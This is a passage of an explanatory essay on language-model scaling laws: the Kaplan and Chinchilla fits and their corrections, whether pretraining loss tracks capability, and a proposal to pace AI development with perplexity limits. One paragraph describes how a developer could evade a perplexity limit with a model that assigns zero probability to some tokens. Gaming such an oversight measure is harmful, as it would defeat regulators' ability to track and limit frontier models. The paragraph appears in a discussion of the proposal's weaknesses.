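The exponents also agree where the two sets of experiments overlap. At one petaflop-day, the reducible loss is 36% of the total, so an exponent of 0.154 on the reducible loss appears as about 0.055 on the total. Kaplan and colleagues measured between 0.050 and 0.057 there. At a thousand petaflop-days, the reducible loss is 16% of the total and the apparent exponent is 0.025. If the floor is real, a straight line fitted to small runs will therefore overstate the gains from much larger ones. Kaplan and colleagues fitted no floor, though they wrote that performance would have to flatten out before the loss reached zero.

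The same results can seem impressive or hopeless depending on whether they are measured against the reducible loss or the total loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute. Halving the total loss takes a million times the compute on Kaplan and colleagues' line, and is impossible on the DeepMind formula because the halved loss, 1.31, is below the floor, E. Both measures describe the curve equally correctly, but the reducible loss is the better guide to how much a developer can still gain. Nobody can observe it directly, because it depends on an estimate of E, which researchers get by extending the fitted curve to infinite model size and infinite text.

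### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind's three estimates put the optimal model size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. This was a bold extrapolation, since the largest of the nine fixed budgets was about 190 times smaller than Gopher's. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model at the top of the range, Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
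| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Perplexity on WikiText-103 | 7.75 | 7.16 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, average over 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also needs about a quarter as much compute to generate each token, because it has a quarter as many parameters.

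The comparison with Gopher is persuasive but imperfect. Chinchilla used a newer optimizer and stored its parameters more precisely during training. When Hoffmann and colleagues tried both changes on a 680-million-parameter model, they clearly beat Gopher's setup, so some of Chinchilla's lead comes from better algorithms. They also warn that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test passages, which makes the perplexity figures less trustworthy than the exam scores. They had only two training runs at this scale.

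Most large models of the time had the same imbalance as Gopher. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. Developers had kept enlarging their models while using almost the same amount of training text.

### The faulty fit

The formula became a standard reference, but its published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI recovered 245 of the original data points from one of DeepMind's charts by reading each model's loss from the color of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was optimal, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20.

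Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, as one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed. Stopping early made the results look implausibly precise. The paper put the exponent relating the best model size to compute between 0.454 and 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

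Their corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. These constants give an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with DeepMind's other two estimates. The exponent for reducible loss rises from 0.154 to 0.178.

Under the corrected formula, a thousandfold increase in compute from one petaflop-day leaves 29% of the reducible loss, compared with 35% under the original formula. It leaves 79% of the total loss, compared with 77%. The corrected formula's higher floor makes added hardware look more valuable measured by reducible loss and slightly less valuable measured by total loss, though both formulas are based on the same training runs.

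The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The gap is small, but loss falls so slowly with added compute that a run with a good split between parameters and training tokens could have matched Gopher's loss with about half its compute.

### Why the two laboratories disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with OpenAI to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it as training goes on. OpenAI had used a schedule designed for very long training on every run, so its shorter runs ended before the rate had come down. Two groups tested this explanation in 2024 and found that it explains little of the disagreement.

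Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point to how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI left out the embedding parameters, the table that converts each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers, because its curves for models of different depths then lined up better. These parameters hardly matter in a large model, but in one with ten million other parameters they make up half the total. Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate results for models of OpenAI's sizes, left out the embeddings, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78 for the best model size. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

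Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the experiment at close to its original scale, with more than 900 training runs. They started by imitating OpenAI's setup, then changed one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size on two collections of web text.

| Change | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
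|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate by model size (constant rate) | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(Their starting point is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI's raw exponent was 0.88, before a correction for batch size.)

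The final layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count makes the smallest models appear to need much less compute than they do. They then seem like the best choice when compute is limited, so the best model size appears to start lower and grow faster with compute than it really does. OpenAI's warmup, an early period when the learning rate rises from near zero, had a similar effect. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, more than some small models should have trained on in total.

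Schedules, DeepMind's own explanation, account for only about 0.03 of the gap. Pearce and Song found the same in their tiny models.

Porian and colleagues also found that better settings lowered the loss a lot in small runs and hardly at all in large ones. Poor settings can therefore make added hardware look more valuable than it is, because they raise the loss mainly in the small runs at the start of the curve.

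### The same chips with different returns

If we multiply the compute of a well-balanced run and vary only how the increase is split between model size and training data, the corrected formula shows how much the measured return depends on that split.

| Rule for spending the extra compute | Reducible loss left after 1,000 times the compute | After 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Best split | 29% | 9% |
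| Kaplan and colleagues' split | 34% | 14% |
| Larger model, same text | 53% | 49% |

Under OpenAI's rule, the text grows only as compute to the power 0.27, so the text term falls with an exponent of 0.27 × 0.366, or about 0.10. That term dominates in the long run, so the measured exponent would be about 0.10, compared with 0.178 for the best split. After a millionfold increase in compute, the rule wastes fifteen-sixteenths of it. If the text doesn't grow at all, the exponent eventually falls to zero.

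The measured return to added compute improved between 2020 and 2022 although the chips stayed the same, because the earlier measurements had mixed the return to hardware with a decision about how to split compute between model size and training data. This complicates Yudkowsky's 2013 question about the value of a thousandfold increase in computing power. Finding a better split is itself a small piece of research, and for a run of Gopher's size it had about the same effect as doubling the compute. The true return to hardware, with algorithms held fixed, is the return along the best split, but researchers can only estimate it along the best split they have found so far.

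### Whether the formula still holds

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) largely confirms DeepMind's guidance. It attributes the rule of a fixed number of tokens per parameter to α and β being nearly equal, since the best ratio scales as compute to the power (α − β)/(α + β). With the corrected constants, that power is about −0.025, so the ratio barely changes as compute grows. The published constants put it at about 0.1, which is why the ratio in the faulty fit rose to 70 tokens per parameter.

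Estimates of the exponent are less settled. Porian and colleagues' best-tuned runs gave about 0.1 for the reducible loss, at much smaller scales than DeepMind's. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refits DeepMind's data with the exponent fixed at 1/6 and gets an irreducible loss of 1.76, between the published and corrected values, with an almost perfect fit. After a thousandfold increase in compute, these exponents leave between 29% and 50% of the reducible loss. A small change in the assumed irreducible loss changes the exponent, and data from a limited range can't determine both precisely. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the fitted constants nearly always depend on which range of runs the researcher includes.

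The form of the equation is also in doubt. Adding the size and text terms separately implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is large or small. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, at Meta, checked this on two grids of several hundred runs and found that size and text help each other. Their fix is to raise the sum to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

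When k = 1, this is DeepMind's formula. The average error for runs well beyond the fitted range fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on the Meta team's own grid, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other grid. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also reports an interaction between size and text.

The old formula is accurate for balanced runs but errs by several percent when a model has far too much or too little text. The two formulas' estimates of the best ratio diverge as compute grows, differing by up to a factor of 100 for the largest models. The Meta team's results favor the new formula, although the team's runs all used less than 10²³ FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold for high-impact models.

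The pattern of falling loss has held up better than any particular set of constants. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code by fitting a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. In the post *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reports its own models' loss on worked mathematics problems. Runs of about 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP reached 0.890, 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587 bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models with different vocabularies. The thousandfold increase in compute leaves 66% of the total loss, a little better than Kaplan and colleagues' 71%. The last drop is the smallest, as a floor would produce, but four points aren't enough to establish one.

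### When the text runs short

DeepMind estimated that compute-optimal training takes about 21 trillion tokens of text for a model with a trillion parameters and 216 trillion for one with ten trillion. Chinchilla's training already repeated some sources, with 3.4 passes through its Wikipedia text.

A developer with no new text can only use extra compute to train a larger model or to repeat the old text. A larger model can at most remove the size term, which is about half the reducible loss at the best split, so the last row of the table above levels off near 49%. Repetition helps somewhat. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes formulas in which each further pass through the same text counts for less than the one before, so the effective amount of data approaches a limit. It treats DeepMind's law as the special case in which text is plentiful and the model sees it once.

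Text quality also matters. Besiroglu and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek found that fewer tokens per parameter worked best when the text was cleaner. Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets would help only if the quality stayed high.

### How laboratories divide compute now

The Meta team reports that leading developers typically choose one ratio of tokens to parameters and predict the loss of larger models trained at that ratio. The ratio they choose may not be the one that minimizes loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, and developers also pay to run their models. Porian and colleagues describe training with far more tokens per parameter as increasingly common.

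Under the corrected formula, halving the model and doubling the text, which gives 80 tokens per parameter, raises the reducible loss by about 3%. Making up for that would take about 18% more training compute, but the smaller model needs half as much compute to generate each token. This trade is clearly worthwhile for a model with many users, so a curve drawn through commercial models will slightly understate what their training compute could have achieved.

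A larger change has been to move compute from pretraining to later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. In late 2024 the press reported that companies were no longer seeing sufficient returns from larger pretraining runs, and many people found OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointing, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) in the AI publication Transformer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages, using a smaller model. Epoch's main explanation is that these stages are hard to scale up. They need good data, which takes time to collect, and a lot of testing, which takes more time and compute on a larger model. OpenAI was also short of time, because Anthropic was already ahead at coding. DeepMind's formula has no term for the compute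 used in these later stages, because it describes only how well a model predicts text.

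## What a loss figure measures and what it leaves out

A thousandfold increase in compute lowers a language model's loss by about 29% on Kaplan and colleagues' curve. Yudkowsky's 2013 question was about ability, though, and nobody wants a low loss for its own sake. Anyone who thinks the scaling laws answer him relies on a short argument:

1. Compute predicts loss. With algorithms fixed and compute well divided, a developer can estimate the loss of a large run from small ones.
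2. Loss tracks capability. A model with a lower loss can do more.
3. Therefore compute predicts capability.

Predictions of loss based on smaller models have held up well. GPT-3's loss came close to a curve fitted to much smaller models, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

The second premise is harder to assess because "tracks" is vague. If it means only that the model with the lower loss is usually more able, the conclusion is that more compute helps, which few people dispute. Working out how much it helps requires knowing how loss converts to ability, and a forecast requires knowing this for values of loss that no model has reached yet.

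OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR. How alarming that is depends on how much capability a given drop in loss represents.

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, published soon after GPT-3 appeared, fits the GPT-3 models' benchmark scores against their losses. It then uses Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to estimate the loss of larger models and predicts their scores from the fit. The fit uses loss instead of model size because OpenAI had trained all the GPT-3 models on the same amount of text, which was inefficient by the scaling laws of the time. This method converts loss into ability, but only for tasks that already have a test.

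### Prediction as compression

The case for the second premise starts from Claude Shannon's information theory, which shows that a good predictor is also a good compressor. A program that gives the next token probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so likely tokens get short codes. The model in the earlier example gave "the", "kitchen" and "floor" probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, so storing them takes 1, 3 and 2 bits, or six altogether. The better model, which gave "floor" a probability of 1/2, needs five. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is the length of the compressed text per token.

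Compressing text well seems to require ability because text records the results of human thinking. Suppose a page reads "3,847 times 2,916 is 11,217,852." Hardly any other page contains that product, so memorizing pages is little help, and the practical way to predict the right digits is to multiply. Predicting the next move in a grandmaster's game requires some idea of what a grandmaster would play. On this view, a model that keeps lowering its loss has to acquire more and more of the skills that produced the text.

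A language model's loss measures how well it predicts what the writer wrote, whether or not the writer was right. If a page gives the wrong answer to a multiplication problem, the model's loss is lower when it assigns that wrong answer a higher probability.

OpenAI's researchers have held the compression view for some time. In a 2025 discussion of how they trained GPT-4.5, they said two features define the GPT approach: they can predict the loss, and a lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways that are hard to pin down. They also said they measure loss on the company's own code because nobody outside has it, so it can't have slipped into the training text.

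### Pachocki's case for perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most ambitious version of the argument on November 22, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He thinks the many techniques of modern AI, each aimed at a particular capability, mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. If he is right, the most important progress to track is in compressors, and perplexity measures it. He wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

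The German AI news site KIberblick gives more of the reasoning. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), Pachocki argues that benchmarks for specific tasks go out of date because models quickly reach the top score. Perplexity has been the same yardstick for years, and in his view it has reliably heralded new abilities. He matches values of log-perplexity on OpenAI's code to what arrived with them:

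- about 0.99 (GPT-3.5): fluent conversation
- about 0.91 (GPT-4): usable step-by-step reasoning
- about 0.76 (a recent model): breakthrough results on open mathematical problems

He recounts that after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor their models has reached a stated milestone.

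Loss fell by only about a sixth, from 0.91 to 0.76, while what the models could do changed enormously. Pachocki takes this as a reason to watch loss closely, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that loss measures the change. Part of the difference between those models also comes from reinforcement learning, so it's unclear from the list how much of the improvement the lower loss produced.

Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied on December 4 with his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, and he stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. He therefore accepts the second premise only for the model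 as it stands when pretraining ends.

### Equal loss on a proof

A loss figure averages over all tokens equally, though most of them matter little to any given task. In a mathematical proof of 1,000 tokens, 995 might be routine, such as restated definitions or equations copied from the line above. The other five decide whether the proof works, for example by determining which quantity to bound or which way an inequality points.

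| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the 995 routine tokens | 0.500 | 0.522 |
| Probability given to each decisive token | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Loss on each decisive token | 4.605 | 0.223 |
| Average loss over the whole proof | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| Chance of producing all five decisive tokens | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 3 |

Model B is slightly worse at routine wording. It typically gives those tokens a probability of 59%, compared with 61% for Model A. Over 995 tokens, this adds as much loss as Model B saves on the five decisive steps, so the two models have the same loss.

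Real proofs leave more room for error than this one, because there are many ways to write a proof and a model can check its work. But real test sets dilute the difference further, so a rare ability can be very valuable and barely affect the loss. If proofs like this make up 1% of the held-out text, improving from Model A's grasp of the decisive steps to Model B's, with no other change, would lower a model's average loss by about 0.0002. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, less than 1% more compute gives the same reduction.

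Someone who accepts the second premise can reply that models rarely gain one skill alone. A model that has learned to find the key step in proofs has probably also improved at finding bugs and following long arguments, and together these improvements lower the loss. I find this reply persuasive for models trained in similar ways on similar text, but it is a claim about how models happen to learn, and the definition of loss does not guarantee it.

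A capable model can also have a very high loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely useful, since almost anything can be written without that letter, but it assigns zero probability to some tokens in the test text. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its loss is infinite. The paper presents this as a way for a company to evade a limit on perplexity, and adds that the crude version would be obvious but subtler ones probably exist.

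On a multiple-choice test, a model's score can also change while its loss on the right answers stays the same. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30. It gets the question right if it spreads the rest evenly over four wrong answers, but not if it gives one of them 0.40. The loss on the right answer is 1.204 in both cases.

### A scale without a fixed unit

A loss of 0.76 does not mean the same thing in every laboratory, partly because laboratories may use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. In the earlier example, "the kitchen floor", a second tokenizer might treat "kitchen floor" as a single token. If the model gives that token a probability of 1/32, the product of 1/8 and 1/4, it predicts the text exactly as well as before. But the loss rises from 1.386 to 2.079, because it is now averaged over two tokens instead of three.

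Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes removes this problem. The phrase takes six bits with either tokenizer and is 18 bytes long with its leading space, so both give 0.33 bits per byte. Developers do not always report loss in this form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He thinks differences in tokenizers, data and training make it hard to compare companies, but less hard to follow one company's models over time.

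Loss also depends on the choice of test text, and converting units doesn't remove that dependence. A model can predict code well and poetry badly. The training text has a similar effect on abilities. For *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), Kim, Chung and colleagues at the Korean company NAVER and the university KAIST trained models with 3.36 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens from each of three web collections, keeping the training method the same. Each collection produced the best score on at least two of eight benchmarks, and the best-scoring collection was always the one whose word frequencies most closely matched the benchmark's.

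They then selected documents from one collection to match a group of seven benchmarks more closely, without changing the amount of training. Accuracy on those seven rose almost in a straight line as the match got closer, while the average on four other benchmarks showed no trend. The models were small and the tests simple, so this may matter less for frontier models. Still, these models did well on different tasks despite using the same compute, a difference no one could have learned from the compute figure in the first premise.

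Pachocki acknowledges that loss is detached from practical tests of what a model can do, and that nobody knows its floor, the irreducible loss. The unknown floor makes even a single company's progress hard to interpret. If OpenAI's loss on its code falls from 0.76 to 0.70 and the floor is 0.60, the company has removed 38% of the loss it could remove. If the floor is 0.30, it has removed 13%. Both floors are invented, but the company's own data would not easily rule out either, for the same reason that researchers disagree about the floor in DeepMind's formula.

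Larsen and colleagues think some of these difficulties matter less for Pachocki's purpose. They believe a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for every company. They also don't need to know what a given loss makes possible, because they want developers to slow down now regardless. This is reasonable for a speed limit, which can work even if no one knows exactly how much harm each speed causes. It doesn't help with the 2013 question, because we still don't know how to convert loss into ability.

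Pretraining loss also leaves out gains from later stages of training, such as training a model to reason step by step, which greatly increases what it can do. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models with the same pretraining loss whose parameters anyone can download. Their scores on a capability index still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best such models. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further work on the later stages, starting from current pretrained models, would be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

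### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky responded to Pachocki's chart with a sentence, which Mowshowitz quotes, saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value of the loss. He argued that people found out what a loss of 0.91 or 0.76 meant by building the model and seeing what it could do. He did not dispute that the loss fell, or that abilities grew as it did.

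Yudkowsky had raised a related doubt in 2021, in a series of written discussions with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. They were arguing about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano expected AI to improve smoothly on measurable tasks, including advancing AI without human help, and he thought extending trends worked extraordinarily well compared with other ways of forecasting. Yudkowsky asked how Christiano would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the measure would capture the change in kind that many people said they had felt.

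Yudkowsky's example was Moravec, who had been right about the growth of computing power but, Yudkowsky thought, wrong about everything he tried to derive from it. Christiano answered that Moravec's 1988 book had put affordable human-equivalent hardware at around 2030, which might yet make him one of the more accurate forecasters of his time. Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky did not offer near-term predictions the two could bet on. That complaint is fair, because an objection that nobody can foresee the abilities gives no more guidance about them than the curve does.

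Some benchmark scores can be predicted from the results of smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successful forecast of GPT-4's average success rate on a set of short programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. On individual problems, however, larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. The report also describes a task where the trend reversed. Earlier models had become worse with size at judging a bet by its expected value instead of its outcome, but GPT-4 did well.

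But Yudkowsky is right about the abilities that people most want to foresee, and Pachocki's expectations support him. Pachocki thinks abilities that will change the field will appear at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know which abilities they will be and allows that perhaps nobody is testing for them today.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had been arguing about the gap between loss and ability since 2022. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described large models as combining predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities. In the GPT-3 family, for example, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got it right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. The loss curve did not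 indicate that the ability to add would appear in that range.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. But on some tasks where small models scored no better than chance, they found that the probability those models gave to the right answer was already improving as model size increased.

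In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps in ability come from the way researchers score answers. Many tests give credit only if every token is right. For example, the loss on each token of a ten-token answer could halve with every hundredfold increase in compute, a smooth power law with an exponent of 0.15, while the share of fully correct answers appears to jump.

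| Compute, relative to the start | Loss per answer token | Probability of each right token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The last column is e raised to the power of −10 times the loss. Although the probabilities changed gradually, a researcher who saw only that column, on a test of a few hundred questions, would report a model that can't do the task, then one that barely can, then a sudden ability.

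When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores became a gradual slope. Using more test questions, they found that the smaller models were slightly better than chance. In a large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

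Their reply is strong evidence that most of the abilities that had seemed to appear abruptly grow continuously. A careful researcher can usually find a measure on which the small model already shows progress. This matters for safety because people could look for early signs of an ability that grows gradually.

A loss figure gives limited help in predicting what a model will be able to do. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", argued in a blog post that all-or-nothing scoring is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no more useful for being close. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2021, when he compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is worth almost nothing. A proof with one false step is also of little use, so for someone who needs the proof, the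 steep curve produced by all-or-nothing scoring is the one that matters.

Forecasting from the smooth curve also requires more than a loss figure. In the example above, the forecaster has to know that the answer is ten tokens long. If it were a hundred tokens long, the model in the last row would still get it right less than 1% of the time. The forecaster also needs the loss on the answer tokens themselves, which can fall faster or slower than the average loss, and some idea of how reliable the model must be to be useful. A developer can measure most of this on small models, but only for tasks that someone has already identified.

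### Loss on the horizontal axis

Most of these charts plotted scores against model size or compute. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, put pretraining loss on the horizontal axis instead, which tests the second premise directly. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and tested them at many points during training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on the tests, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly.

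This is the best evidence for the second premise in this dispute, and it suggests that models trained alike do not usually diverge as Models A and B do. A large limitation is that Du and colleagues used the same text, tokenizer and network design throughout, while developers change all three between model generations.

The experiment also complicates the claim that sharp changes come only from harsh scoring. On some tasks, including a broad exam and a set of school mathematics problems, models performed at chance until their loss fell below about 2.2 and then improved steadily. The bend remained when the researchers switched to scores that change smoothly with the model's probabilities. Ability can still be continuous in the loss, since the curve bends rather than jumps. But a researcher whose best model had a loss of 2.5 would have seen a flat line on those tasks, with no sign that performance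 would start to improve at about 2.2.

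## Models with equal loss and unequal capability

Du and colleagues worked with models that had all been trained in the same way. Companies kept their loss figures secret, so outsiders could not check whether equal loss still meant equal ability in the leading commercial models. That changed when OpenAI published its record in November 2026 and Anthropic followed in December.

### The two loss records

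OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase, testing each one after pretraining. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, and the loss then stayed nearly flat for a long time, except for the larger GPT-4.5, at 0.876. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had hardly a lower loss, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, reaching 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) took these results as evidence that pretraining was still improving.

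Anthropic's record begins with Claude 1, which had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus reached 0.295 a year later, and three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. The loss fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.225 for an internal model in November. These figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), in which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes the article where Jared Kaplan released the record.

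Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses aren't directly comparable, because each company uses its own data and its own units. If they were, Claude 1 would predict text far better than GPT-6.2 Astra, a model more than three years newer. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's statement that only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Percentage changes at least don't depend on the units. Between March 2023 and the companies' strongest public models of late 2026, the loss fell by about 24% at Anthropic and 16% at OpenAI. But one company's code may be harder to predict than the other's, so this doesn't show that Anthropic improved more.

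Testing on code could also distort the shape of a curve. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern about OpenAI's record, because newer models train on more code and may therefore improve faster on code than on other text. Ivanov checked Ord's concern on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that loss on code, on web pages and on a miscellaneous mixture rose and fell together. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

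### A score to compare with the loss

To test whether loss tracks capability, we also need a measure of capability. Kaplan used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a description of the method, explains that it uses item response theory, a technique that also lets exam boards compare students who sat different papers. In a common form of the theory, a model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

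P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model one unit above a problem's difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and a model two units above solves it 88% of the time. A fitting program estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the results, so a model can receive a score without taking every test.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A ten-point gain is therefore half the distance between those two models. Like ten points of IQ, it does not necessarily represent the same increase in usefulness everywhere on the scale.

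### The pairs that come apart

The table's losses and its scores on Anthropic's index come from 机器之心's account. The last column gives scores that Epoch AI calculated independently of Anthropic.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |
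| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.)

The two indices agree to within about two points on every model here, so the gaps don't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Some gaps are better supported than others, though. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude 3.6 Sonnet runs from about 130 to 139, so it may have been no better than its predecessor. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 139.7 to 143.1, is entirely above that range, so its improvement is clear.

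The capability gap between GPT-4o and o3 is much larger. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, the difference in their losses is equivalent to about 5% more compute. Yet o3 scores 18 points higher on Epoch AI's index and 22 points higher on Anthropic's. Epoch AI found that the best models without reasoning training had gained about six points a year. At that rate, an 18-point gain would take about three years, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o.

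GPT-4.5 is the strongest counterexample because it has a lower loss on code than o3 but scores about ten points worse. The intervals for the two models are far apart.

### What training adds after pretraining

A pretrained model continues a text much as its training text would. Given a math problem, it may write a correct solution or a mistaken answer like those people post in forums.

Reinforcement learning changes what the model tends to write. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more probable. The model learns to split problems into parts, check its work and go back when something looks wrong. The pretrained model could often do each of these things, but it seldom did them unprompted because people rarely write out their checks.

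A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a 20-step problem about 12% of the time. If it learns to check each step and corrects half of its errors, its success rate per step rises to 95% and it solves the problem 36% of the time. If it corrects four-fifths of its errors, those rates rise to 98% and 67%. The checks use extra tokens, so the gain also depends on letting the model write for longer before it answers.

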